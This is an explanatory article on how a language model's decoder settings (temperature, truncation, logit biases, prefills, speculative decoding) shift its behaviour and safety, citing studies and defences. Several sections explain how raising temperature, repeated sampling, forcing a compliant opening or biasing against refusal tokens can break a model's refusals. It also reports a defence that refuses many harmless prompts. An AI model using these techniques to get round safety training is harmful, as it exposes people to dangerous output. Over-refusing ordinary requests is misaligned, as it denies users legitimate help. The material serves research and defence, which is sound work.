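# How Changes to a Language Model's Decoder Alter Its Behavior and Safety

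## How a decoder turns a model's scores into text

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a score to every token that could come next. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word. A separate piece of software, the decoder, converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. (Engineers also use "decoder" for a type of network architecture.) Most chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents write by repeating this loop.

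People can often change a decoder's settings without touching the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. A company that serves the model can ban certain words or require answers in a rigid format. A customer can turn up the randomness. Someone who runs a downloaded model can change anything. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests by shifting the same probabilities that the decoder later works on, so a change to the decoder can also change how safely the model behaves. This raises the practical questions of how large that effect is for each kind of change and whether safety tests should use the decoder that customers actually get.

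### From scores to a token

The raw scores go by the name of logits. They can be positive or negative, and there is one for each entry in a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The decoder turns them into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. The exponential makes every value positive, and the denominator makes the values add up to 1.

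Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give an example small enough to compute by hand. A customer-support agent handling a refund dispute has a vocabulary of four tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. Their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Exponentiating these gives 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, and dividing each by their total, about 19.125, gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

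To sample, the decoder lays these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a number from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but repeats exactly when started from the same seed. A draw of 0.70 falls in the second stretch, between 0.637 and 0.839, so the agent escalates the case even though looking up the order was three times as likely. A decoder can also use greedy decoding, which skips the draw and always takes the most likely token.

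Temperature changes the odds between tokens but not their ranking. The ratio of two probabilities is $e^{(z_i-z_j)/T}$, so in the example, looking up the order is about 33 times as likely as denying the request at temperature 1, roughly 1,100 times as likely at 0.5, and less than 6 times as likely at 2. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software that accepts the value usually treats it as greedy decoding.

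Truncation discards unlikely tokens before the draw and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, adds tokens from most to least likely until their total probability reaches $p$, so it keeps fewer tokens when the model is more confident. With $p = 0.9$, the support agent keeps three options and can no longer deny the request. The settings also interact. If the decoder first applies a temperature of 0.5, the top two options hold more than 0.9 of the probability, so the agent can no longer ask for clarification either.

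### How one token redirects an answer

Once the decoder has picked a token, it adds the token to the input, which the network uses to score the next position. The network does not record whether it gave that token a high score. The token therefore affects later scores in the same way whether it came from an unlikely random draw, replaced a banned highest-scoring token, or was inserted by someone else.

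Replacing one likely token with another usually does no harm. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) presents the hypothesis that, although most likely alternatives change only surface features, some individual tokens lead to quite different outcomes. Its example is a story in which the model samples "hotel" when it could have sampled "spaceship". The choice of token matters more in an agent, because software parses the text into actions. If Hydari and Iqbal's agent escalates the case instead of looking up the order, it calls a different tool, gets a different reply and reads different text from then on.

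The effects of a decoder setting are hard to predict from the setting itself. The setting acts on one token at a time, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ different 20-token continuations, so nobody can list the ones that a small change in the odds makes more likely.

### What a decoder can change

The survey *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "decoding" to mean the procedures that turn a model's output distributions into output sequences while the model is running. Changes to these procedures can affect the candidate tokens in four ways.

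A decoder can reweight tokens by changing their scores. A logit bias adds a fixed number $b$ to the logits of chosen tokens, which multiplies their odds against the remaining tokens by $e^b$. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, so its effect depends on the text so far. Temperature reweights the whole vocabulary at once.

A decoder can remove tokens from consideration. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes how top-k does this by setting the logits of all but the k highest-scoring tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero. Constrained decoding applies the same mask to every token that would break a required format, such as JSON. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) accordingly lists it with top-k and top-p as a restriction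 of the vocabulary. Unlike top-k, which removes only tokens the model scores lower, constrained decoding can remove the model's highest-scoring token.

A decoder can also force a particular token. According to *logits process*, a page in the documentation of EasyDeL, a software library for running models, the library does this by setting the forced token's logit to 0 and all others to minus infinity at a chosen position. The forced token then has probability 1, whatever the network computed. A token forced at the start of the model's answer is called a prefill.

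They can also replace the source of randomness. Some watermarks, hidden statistical marks that let a detector recognize machine-written text, leave the probabilities unchanged and use a secret key to pick the point on the line. Others work by reweighting, adding a small bias to a secret set of tokens.

vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, offers most of this in one place. In a version of its *Sampling Parameters* documentation, the options for a request include a logit bias, banned words, a list of the only tokens allowed, a required format, and arbitrary code that edits the logits.

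Several other ways of changing a model's behavior lie outside the decoder. Prompting changes the network's input text. Fine-tuning changes the weights. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, which slightly shifts the logits that the decoder receives. Activation steering edits the network's internal values while it runs. A filter on finished text blocks or replaces an answer after the decoder has produced it. Prefills are harder to classify because the forced tokens enter the network as input, like a prompt, but are part of the answer, which the model would normally generate entirely itself.

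### The trained and the served distribution

Comparing decoders requires a baseline, and the trained distribution serves as one. It is the probabilities that the finished model assigns to outputs when its logits are sampled unaltered, at temperature 1 with nothing added, removed or forced. The served distribution is the one that users' outputs are drawn from, after all of the decoder's changes. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a tool for bounding the probability that a model's output meets a requirement, makes the same distinction. In that paper, decoding settings modify a base distribution, and any bound holds for the modified one.

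A standard measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For served probabilities $s_i$ and trained probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s \,\|\, p) = \sum_i s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

It is zero when the two agree and grows as the decoder favors tokens that the model considers unlikely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The table shows the effects of several changes to the support agent's logits. Hydari and Iqbal computed the probabilities in the first three rows, and the other values follow from the same four scores.

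| Decoder | Look up | Escalate | Clarify | Deny | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.143 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.103 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.649 | 0.206 | 0.145 | 0 | 0.019 |
| Top-k 2 | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0.176 |
| Bias of +3.5 on "deny" | 0.394 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.394 | 0.897 |
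| "Deny" forced | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.951 |

For any truncation or mask, the divergence from served to trained is $-\ln$ of the total probability that the model gave to the surviving tokens, so cutting off a 2% tail produces a divergence of only about 0.02 nats. The divergence from trained to served is infinite if the decoder bans even one token, because the decoder then gives zero probability to a token that the model could have produced.

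The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over the texts that the served distribution produces. A top-p cut as mild as the one in the table, repeated over about 200 tokens, adds up to as many nats as forcing one denial. The cut might make the prose slightly blander, while forcing the denial reverses the decision, so the divergence measures distance from the model's own odds but is a poor guide to harm.

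### A hard case for the trained distribution

It is hard to treat the trained distribution as the behavior the developer intended, and every departure from it as damage, because training itself can use a decoder that alters the model's distribution. In reinforcement learning, the model writes practice answers through a decoder, a grader scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that sampling practice answers at a temperature of 1.2 made early training more stable. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains that the distribution that generates the answers matches the model's own only at temperature 1.

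Truncation shows the problem most clearly. The developers of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 used top-p and top-k sampling in training so that extremely unlikely tokens would not become training targets. According to their technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), they also recorded which tokens the sampler had excluded and applied the same exclusions when updating the weights. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, show mathematically that such a correction optimizes the truncated distribution and does not directly adjust the excluded tokens' logits at that step. For a model trained this way, switching truncation off in deployment would restore the "unaltered" distribution but also let the model draw tokens that it could not sample during this stage of training.

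Without the correction, the decoder used in training affects the model's weights. Wang and colleagues took a partly trained reasoning model with 9 billion parameters, which answered 78.7% of a set of unseen math problems correctly, and trained it for ten more steps. Accuracy fell to 75.3% when they sampled with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95 and no correction, and rose to 84.0% when they sampled without truncation and kept everything else the same. These figures are averages over four runs. The researchers tested both versions with the same truncated decoder, so the difference comes from the weights.

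Nobody outside the companies can tell how common this is. Of the 105 technical reports and training recipes that Wang and colleagues counted, 46 used sampling without truncation at a temperature that the optimizer also applied, 9 used truncation or an unmatched temperature, and 50 did not disclose their settings. Those 50 include most of the reports on large models. The settings commonly cited for open models, such as top-p 0.95 with top-k 20, are evaluation settings and may not have been used in training.

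Even unaltered logits depend slightly on the software that computes them. Developers typically generate practice answers with a fast inference engine and compute weight updates with a separate trainer. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the two give different token probabilities at identical weights because their numerical routines and precision differ. The gaps are mostly tiny. But *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces one sentence of a math answer by the open model Qwen3-8B and finds a position where the two programs have different top tokens. The trainer's would have ended the clause with a colon and a line break.

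The trained distribution is still a useful reference point for measuring changes, provided one specifies the weights, the inference engine and the numerical precision. A served distribution that differs from it may well be closer to what the developer wanted.

### Why refusals hang on the first few tokens

Safety training usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written examples, including refusals of harmful requests. Preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, then makes the model more likely to give answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. Both parts teach refusal by changing the weights so that, after a harmful request, tokens like "I cannot" become very likely and tokens like "Sure" very unlikely. The model contains no separate mechanism that blocks the answer, though a company may add filters around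 it.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how narrow that change can be. On 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. They then forced the base versions of the Llama and Gemma models, which had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that such an apology leads into a refusal, so safety training could get most of its effect by making those opening words more likely.

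To test this, Qi and colleagues ran harmful answers through the safety-trained and base models and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two at each position. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it with nearly the same probabilities as the base model. They attribute this to the training data. People do not write examples that start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal is rarely penalized for how it continues a harmful opening, because it rarely produces one.

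If the refusal depends on a few opening tokens, anything that changes their probabilities can decide the whole answer, making the model more or less likely to refuse. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined models under jailbreak attacks, which are prompts crafted to get past safety training. It found that even where "Sure" dominated the first position, openings such as "Sorry" were still among the top candidates. Its defense changes the decoder to compare the model's probabilities with those of a copy given extra safety training. For the first few steps, it raises the probabilities of tokens to which the copy gives higher probability, before returning to normal decoding.

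These measurements come from small models of 2023 and 2024, and newer training methods try to spread the effect out. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for models that reason before they answer, reports that divergence from the base model stays high throughout the reasoning and final answer on a safety dataset, but very low on general questions. Sustained divergence shows that the odds changed throughout the text, but not that refusal became more likely. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a design in which the model first assesses the request and then writes a token that states its decision. The divergence between the versions with and without safety training builds during the assessment, peaks around the decision token and then fades. The paper presents this as removing the single point of attack that a refusal prefix offers, but the design may just move that point, since anyone who can force tokens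 can target the decision token instead.

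## Temperature, truncation and the stability of refusals

Temperature and truncation are the decoder settings that people change most casually, and both directly affect how likely a model is to refuse. Suppose that after a harmful request a model gives a probability of 0.96 to an opening that leads into a refusal, 0.02 to "Sure", and 0.012 and 0.008 to two other openings. At temperature 1 with top-p 0.9, the refusal opening alone exceeds the 0.9 threshold, so the decoder discards the others and never picks "Sure". Raising top-p to 1 keeps all four openings, and the decoder picks "Sure" 2% of the time. If top-p stays at 0.9 but the temperature rises to 2, each probability becomes proportional to its square root, so the refusal opening falls to 0.74 and "Sure" rises to 0.11. It now takes three openings to reach the threshold, and after the decoder rescales their probabilities, it picks "Sure"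 about 11.5% of the time.

The effect of sampling a less likely opening depends on what follows it, which is often still a refusal. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) sorted thousands of answers by the open model Qwen2.5-7B to harmful requests that it refused under greedy decoding. When the temperature rose from 1 to 2, the share of answers with a stock opening such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, but the share that coherently took up the request rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Most of the remaining answers were refusals with less common wording.

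The same researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt. On all seven models they tried, it predicted almost perfectly whether the greedy answer would be a refusal. The model therefore seems largely disposed to refuse before it writes anything, though a refusal may be easiest to break in its first few words. Randomly sampling those words from the model's own alternatives pushes it away from refusing much less than forcing it to begin with "Sure".

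### From the 2023 attack to larger measurements

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues made decoder settings a safety topic in 2023 with *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. Their attack required no specially crafted prompt or retraining. According to Howard and colleagues' summary, varying settings such as temperature was enough to substantially raise the rate of harmful answers from open models of that time. Later results are less uniform.

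Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested temperature as part of their study of fine-tuning, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on harmless instructions, then gave them the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark at temperatures 0 and 0.7. The Llama-based models always fulfilled more requests on average at 0.7, while temperature made no discernible difference for the Mistral-based models. Even for Llama, results from training runs that differed only in their random seed overlapped so much that a researcher with a single run could have concluded the opposite.

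Their settings were also mild. A temperature of 0.7 favors likely tokens more than the trained distribution does, and the decoder used min-p truncation at 0.1, which drops every token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. In the example above, this truncation would remove every alternative to the refusal. The Mistral result is therefore weak evidence about what happens at higher temperatures or with looser truncation.

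In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) switched truncation off and tested how consistently models respond to the same harmful prompt. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful requests, phrased plainly and without jailbreak tricks, at four temperatures with five random seeds per temperature. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled the 70,080 answers as refusal, partial help or compliance. A prompt "flips" at a given temperature if a model's five answers to it do not all get the same label. Averaged over the models, the flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0, 13.9% at 0.3, 16.8% at 0.7 and 19.4% at 1.0.

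Greedy decoding should not produce flips. Part of the 7.8% flip rate at temperature 0 probably comes from rounding on GPUs, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. At that temperature, Qwen 2.5 produced five identical texts for only 17.6% of the prompts. Another part comes from the judge, which gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 Qwen prompts whose five answers were byte-for-byte identical. The rise of about 12 points from temperature 0 to temperature 1 is a better estimate of what sampling adds than the 19.4% at temperature 1.

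A flip does not necessarily mean that the model gave a harmful answer. The compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, and Larsen suspects that some answers there were too incoherent to help anyone. Many flips are between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the share of prompts that flipped anywhere across the twenty settings fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Responses were least stable on subjects where it is least clear that a request is harmful. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests that keyword matching identified as copyright-related were unstable (fewer than 16 of 20 labels agreed), compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

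Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation draws from the model's trained distribution, so the decoder did not introduce the instability that Larsen found at that setting. Training left the model with some probability of refusing those prompts and some probability of complying, and greedy decoding hides this by always giving the same response to a given prompt.

This affects anyone who tests each prompt once. Larsen estimated that for Llama 3.1 8B, with all temperatures pooled, a single answer disagrees with the majority of the twenty on about 7.5% of prompts (7.6% in one passage of the paper). At a fixed temperature, the disagreement rate was 1.3% under greedy decoding and 9.7% at temperature 1.0. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because each sampled answer also counted toward the majority it was compared with.

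### When hot text looks safe

Larsen tested temperatures only up to 1. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, at temperatures up to 1.6, with top-p fixed at 0.9. They gave it harmful requests from two sets, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to mark unsafe answers. They also used SORRY-Bench's own judge, a smaller model trained to decide whether an answer fulfills the request.

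| Temperature | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on AILuminate | Fulfilled, by SORRY-Bench's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 5.4% | 14.7% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 5.4% | 12.6% |
| 0.7 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 12.2% |
| 1.0 | 3.4% | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| 1.3 | 8.3% | 14.1% | 5.7% |
| 1.6 | 5.7% | 11.2% | 0.0% |

The unsafe rate hardly changes between temperatures 0 and 1. On SORRY-Bench, it varied by 0.9 points across this range, the same as the difference between two separate runs at temperature 0. The choice of truncation method also made little difference at temperature 1, where top-k 50 and min-p 0.1 gave unsafe rates within a point of top-p 0.9.

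The unsafe rate then more than doubles at 1.3 and drops again at 1.6. The last column shows that no answer at 1.6 fulfilled its request, which Latif and colleagues take as a sign of degenerate text, so the drop does not mean that the model went back to refusing. A high temperature spreads probability over thousands of tokens that make no sense in context, and top-p sampling has to include many of them to reach 0.9. If each token has a 2% chance of being nonsense, a 100-token answer has only about a 13% chance of containing none. Errors also compound because later tokens build on them. Howard and colleagues found the same degeneration in Llama-3.1-8B with top-p 0.9. Their detector flagged 70.5% of answers as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at 2.0.

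Garbled text is neither a refusal nor a useful answer, but a test that counts every answer without usable harm as safe will count it as safe. The rise at 1.3 is also hard to interpret, because the two judges already disagree at that temperature. Compared with 1.0, Haiku labeled more than twice as many SORRY-Bench answers unsafe, while the benchmark's own judge counted barely a third as many fulfilled requests. The partly garbled answers may contain harmful fragments that do not amount to real assistance, but this is a guess, since only one model was tested and no human read the texts.

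High temperatures can make a model's text incoherent, which has given some accidental protection against harmful answers. Newer truncation methods such as min-p and p-less sampling remove this protection because they adapt the cutoff to how flat the distribution is, so text can stay readable even at temperature 2. If the decoder then samples a compliant opening to a harmful request, a readable answer can follow.

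### Asking again

An average rate also understates what a persistent user can get. If a prompt yields a compliant answer with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one in $n$ independent tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

so a 1% risk becomes 9.6% after ten tries and 63% after a hundred. Repetition needs only some randomness, so it can work even where a company has withdrawn the temperature setting from its interface.

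Howard and colleagues tested the stability of refusals in seven open models, including Google's Gemma 4 family and Qwen3.8-27B, by sampling ten answers to each prompt that the model refused under greedy decoding. The share of these prompts that produced at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal ranged from 3% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 17% (Qwen2.5-7B) at temperature 1, and from 14.5% to 38% at temperature 2. Some of the prompts were harmless and the model should have answered them, so not every broken refusal is a safety failure.

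These numbers are lower than the formula would give if every prompt carried the same risk. A single answer at temperature 2 failed to refuse 8.1% of the time on average, so with equal risk, 57% of prompts would get at least one such answer in ten tries. The risk is instead concentrated in some of the prompts, and others were refused in all ten draws.

Larsen reports a more alarming figure, a median of two expected queries before the first compliance. It covers only the 454 pairs of prompt and model, out of 3,504, in which at least one of the twenty answers complied. Since an expected wait of two queries corresponds to a compliance rate of one half, the figure mostly describes requests that the models often answered. Twenty answers per pair are also too few to tell us much about requests that a model would answer only once in several hundred tries.

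### Decoders that protect the refusal

Greedy decoding would avoid much of this, but people raise the temperature to get varied stories or many different attempts at one problem. Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding, which uses greedy decoding to decide whether the model refuses and ordinary sampling to write everything else.

1. The decoder generates up to three tokens greedily. After each one it compares the text with a list of refusal openings for that model. "I" still fits, because "I cannot" starts that way, but "Here" does not.
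2. If the text stops fitting, the decoder throws it away and samples a complete answer from the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
3. If all three tokens fit, greedy decoding continues until the answer ends or reaches 128 tokens. The user gets this greedy refusal, unless the text stops fitting along the way, in which case the decoder discards it and samples as in step 2.

The list combines a standard set of openings, a few the researchers wrote by hand, and between 2 and 20 they extracted from each model's own refusals. The serving engine keeps its computation on the prompt in memory, so starting over takes little compute. Because the decoder discards all the trial text, any prompt it sends on to sampling gets the same distribution it would have had without the gate.

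On 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts at temperature 2, the method raised the share of greedy refusals that remained refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. In the weakest case, Qwen3.8-27B on prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, the share rose from 84.0% to 96.1%. With ten answers per prompt, the share of greedily refused prompts that received at least one non-refusal fell to between 1.5% and 12%, depending on the model. For prompts that the model does not refuse, the method increased the median delay by 2.2% to 4.3%, whereas writing a full greedy answer first nearly doubles it. A variant skips the greedy trial when the classifier on internal values is confident, which reduces the increase to 0.5% or less, but for six of the seven models the researchers had computed those values in advance.

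The gate preserves both mistaken and justified refusals. Sampling sometimes produces an answer to a harmless question that the model refuses under greedy decoding, and the gate prevents this. Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6% of the harmless prompts in the benchmark JailbreakBench under direct sampling and 68.5% with the gate. The method also does nothing about harmful requests that the model already answers under greedy decoding, and it misses refusals with unusual openings. It failed to recognize a fifth of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, though the model still refused most of those prompts when sampled. The researchers ran the models without a reasoning phase, so refusals came at the start of the output, where the gate checks for them.

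SafeDecoding, a 2024 defense, changes the token probabilities themselves to favor openings that are likely under a safety-trained copy of the model. Howard and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, applying it to the first two tokens and sampling the rest normally. The table compares the results at temperature 2, using each dataset's own labels for which prompts a model should refuse. XSTest is a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous, along with harmful counterparts.

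| | Direct sampling | Refusal-gated | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused, JailbreakBench | 86.3% | 92.3% | 99.7% |
| Harmful prompts refused, XSTest | 91.3% | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| Harmful prompts refused, WildJailbreak | 71.9% | 75.7% | 93.4% |
| Harmless prompts answered, JailbreakBench | 88.1% | 86.4% | 33.9% |
| Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | 88.5% | 86.5% | 56.2% |
| Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 93.0% | 91.9% | 70.9% |

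SafeDecoding refuses many harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer, but it also refuses two thirds of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench. These results come from a paper proposing a rival method, and the test had to use a safety-tuned model built for Llama 3 instead of 3.1, which may have hurt SafeDecoding's performance. Still, steering the first two tokens was enough to reverse most answers to the harmless requests, as one would expect if the opening of a response largely determines whether it is a refusal.

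### Speculative decoding, which should change nothing

Speculative decoding also adds a second model to the decoder, but its purpose is speed. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them all in one pass. The draft model may have much weaker safety training than the target, which raises the concern that some of the draft model's behavior could affect the output.

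In its exact form the method rules this out. Let $q(x)$ be the draft's probability for a token and $p(x)$ the target's. The decoder accepts a proposed token with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. After a rejection it draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, p(x)-q(x))$. The total probability of ending up with token $x$ is then

$$\min(q(x),\,p(x)) + \max(0,\,p(x)-q(x)) = p(x)$$

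which is the target's own probability, however bad the draft is. A poor draft only causes more rejections and slows things down. At temperature 0 the rule becomes simpler still: the decoder keeps a proposed token only if it is the target's top choice.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested whether real software meets this guarantee. After a core experiment of 16,783 samples, he ran 48,072 more on the serving engine vLLM, with models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. In the harshest test, he trained a draft model on reversed human preferences so that it favored harmful answers. On its own, this draft refused 2% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the normal draft. When paired with an unmodified target model, the two drafts led to byte-for-byte identical output in all 4,006 samples. In the core experiment, about 9% of outputs differed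 between speculative and ordinary decoding, which Kadadekar attributes to rounding. His safety classifier's verdict changed in only 10 of 2,859 comparisons.

The test is a useful check for bugs, but its size is misleading. Half of the 48,072 samples repeat the same prompts with new random seeds, which changed nothing at temperature 0. Another 4,006 come from a 70-billion-parameter model that Kadadekar never ran without the draft, so they have no baseline. A single comparison could reliably detect only shifts of about 7 to 8 percentage points or more.

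A draft model has the least influence on the output at temperature 0. Some systems use typical acceptance, a looser rule that gains speed by keeping draft tokens the exact rule might reject. At temperature 0 it behaves almost like the exact rule, and Kadadekar found no effect on safety. He did not test it at higher temperatures, where it can let the draft model influence the answer.

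## Logit biases

Temperature and truncation apply one rule to the whole vocabulary. A logit bias lets the sender of a request single out particular tokens. With a bias of $b_i$ on token $i$, and zero on every token not listed, the probabilities at temperature 1 become

$$p'_i = \frac{e^{z_i+b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+b_j}} = \frac{p_i\,e^{b_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{b_j}}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability without the bias.

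Suppose that, after a harmful request, a model gives a probability of 0.90 to a first token that leads to a refusal, 0.08 to one that leads to compliance and 0.02 to one that leads to other text. A bias of −5 on the refusal token multiplies its 0.90 by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067, which leaves 0.006. The three values now add up to 0.106, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.06 for refusal, 0.75 for compliance and 0.19 for other text. Compliance is still four times as likely as other text.

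OpenAI accepts biases from −100 to 100 on the models that support them. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its cloud, describes a bias of −100 as banning a token and a bias of 100 as making it the only token selected. A bias of −100 divides a token's odds by about $3 \times 10^{43}$.

Banning a word with a logit bias doesn't stop a model from expressing the same meaning in another way. In September 2024, a user of OpenAI's developer forum asked GPT-4o to say "Hello World" while banning the two tokens that normally spell it, and the model wrote "hello, world!" instead. When the user banned those tokens too, the model used yet another spelling. Biases can suppress refusals, because a model that cannot open with its usual apology may open with an answer. But it can also refuse in other words. Howard and colleagues found that models seem largely disposed to refuse before they write anything,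 which suggests that this will happen often.

### What people use biases for

Logit biases are often used for classification. In *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a post on Google's developer forum, a company moving its products from OpenAI to Gemini explains that it relies on biases to ban words and to make the model choose from a short list, such as yes or no. Adding the same large bias to both answers leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.03 and "No" 0.01, and the remaining 0.96 goes to openings like "It depends", the biased decoder returns "Yes" 75% of the time. The output doesn't show that, without the bias, the model would have begun with something else 96% of the time.

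The other everyday use of logit biases is banning terms. The game company Latitude described how it did this in *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, written about six months after the GPT-3 beta began. Players of its text adventure AI Dungeon could ban words from their stories, and some banned "suddenly" because it tended to come just before their character died. The company also kept its own lists of inappropriate tokens for the game's safe mode.

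The newest use of logit biases is closer to training. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, learned a bias for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and added the same biases at every decoding step. They had the model answer practice questions and estimated, for each token, how often an answer would be correct if that token were placed at a random position. Because the model generates some tokens more often than others, they divided each observation by the probability the model had given the token. The bias is the logarithm of the estimate, smoothed and centered on zero.

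Accuracy on 5,000 problems from the MATH benchmark rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. The gain on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was under one point and well within the margin of error. On the science benchmark GPQA, the gain was three more correct answers out of 45. The learned biases make digits, mathematical formatting and a clear ending more likely, and restating the question less likely. They cannot supply the reasoning, because the ideal correction depends on the text so far and a fixed list applies the same correction at every step. When Cohen and colleagues trained the biases to shorten answers instead, the strongest settings made the model stop too early and lose accuracy.

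### How bans go wrong

Most accidents with bans come from the difference between words and tokens. In one demonstration, Latitude asks GPT-3 for the capital of France. The token " Paris", with its leading space, has a probability of 41%. A bias of −1 lowers it to 20%, still just ahead of " par" at 18%. A bias of −10 suppresses it, but GPT-3 then answers " paris" in lower case, built from the tokens " par" and "is". When " par" is suppressed as well, GPT-3 answers "France is a country".

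To ban "suddenly", Latitude therefore searched the vocabulary for every variant and found three single tokens, which differed in capitalization and leading space. Token numbers also change between models. A forum user pointed out in *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation* that OpenAI's help article on biases gave the numbers for "time" from the GPT-3 vocabulary, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a different one. Anyone who used those numbers with a newer model would have banned two other tokens instead of "time". OpenAI has since rewritten the article to look up the numbers for the chosen model.

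Words without a token of their own cause the opposite problem. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning its first token blocks every other word that starts with that token. Latitude accepted this side effect for longer words and admitted that it blocked some acceptable rare words.

Token bans do more damage as the list of banned patterns grows. Paech and colleagues wanted to rid the open model Gemma-3-12B of phrases it overuses in fiction, such as the name "Elara", which it wrote about 85,000 times as often as human authors do. They found token bans unusable at 2,000 patterns. At 8,000, writing quality fell to 28 out of 100, as scored by GPT-5, and the text contained repetition, misspellings and incoherent passages. Their alternative waits until a whole banned phrase has appeared, then goes back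 to its first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. At full strength, this method removed all the banned phrases and slightly improved the quality score, but going back so often cut generation speed by 69% to 96%.

Even when a ban targets the right token, the model can substitute a word from another language. In the forum thread *Gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 outputs non-English words*, xiao.lu describes a business application that must never use the word "online". With the word banned, GPT-4o mini summarized an English customer chat in English but used "онлайн", the Russian word for "online". Other runs produced Korean, and when "free" was banned, the model used the Chinese word for it. Telling the model to answer only in English did not help, and another instruction led it to write the entire summary in Spanish. xiao.lu could not reproduce the problem in other GPT-4o models.

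Such cases arise partly because banning a token with probability $p$ multiplies the probability of every other token by $1/(1-p)$. If the model gave "online" a probability of 99.9%, banning it makes each alternative a thousand times as likely, including ones the model would almost never have produced. Banning a token is therefore riskiest where the model is most certain of it, as when a summary has to repeat the customer's own word.

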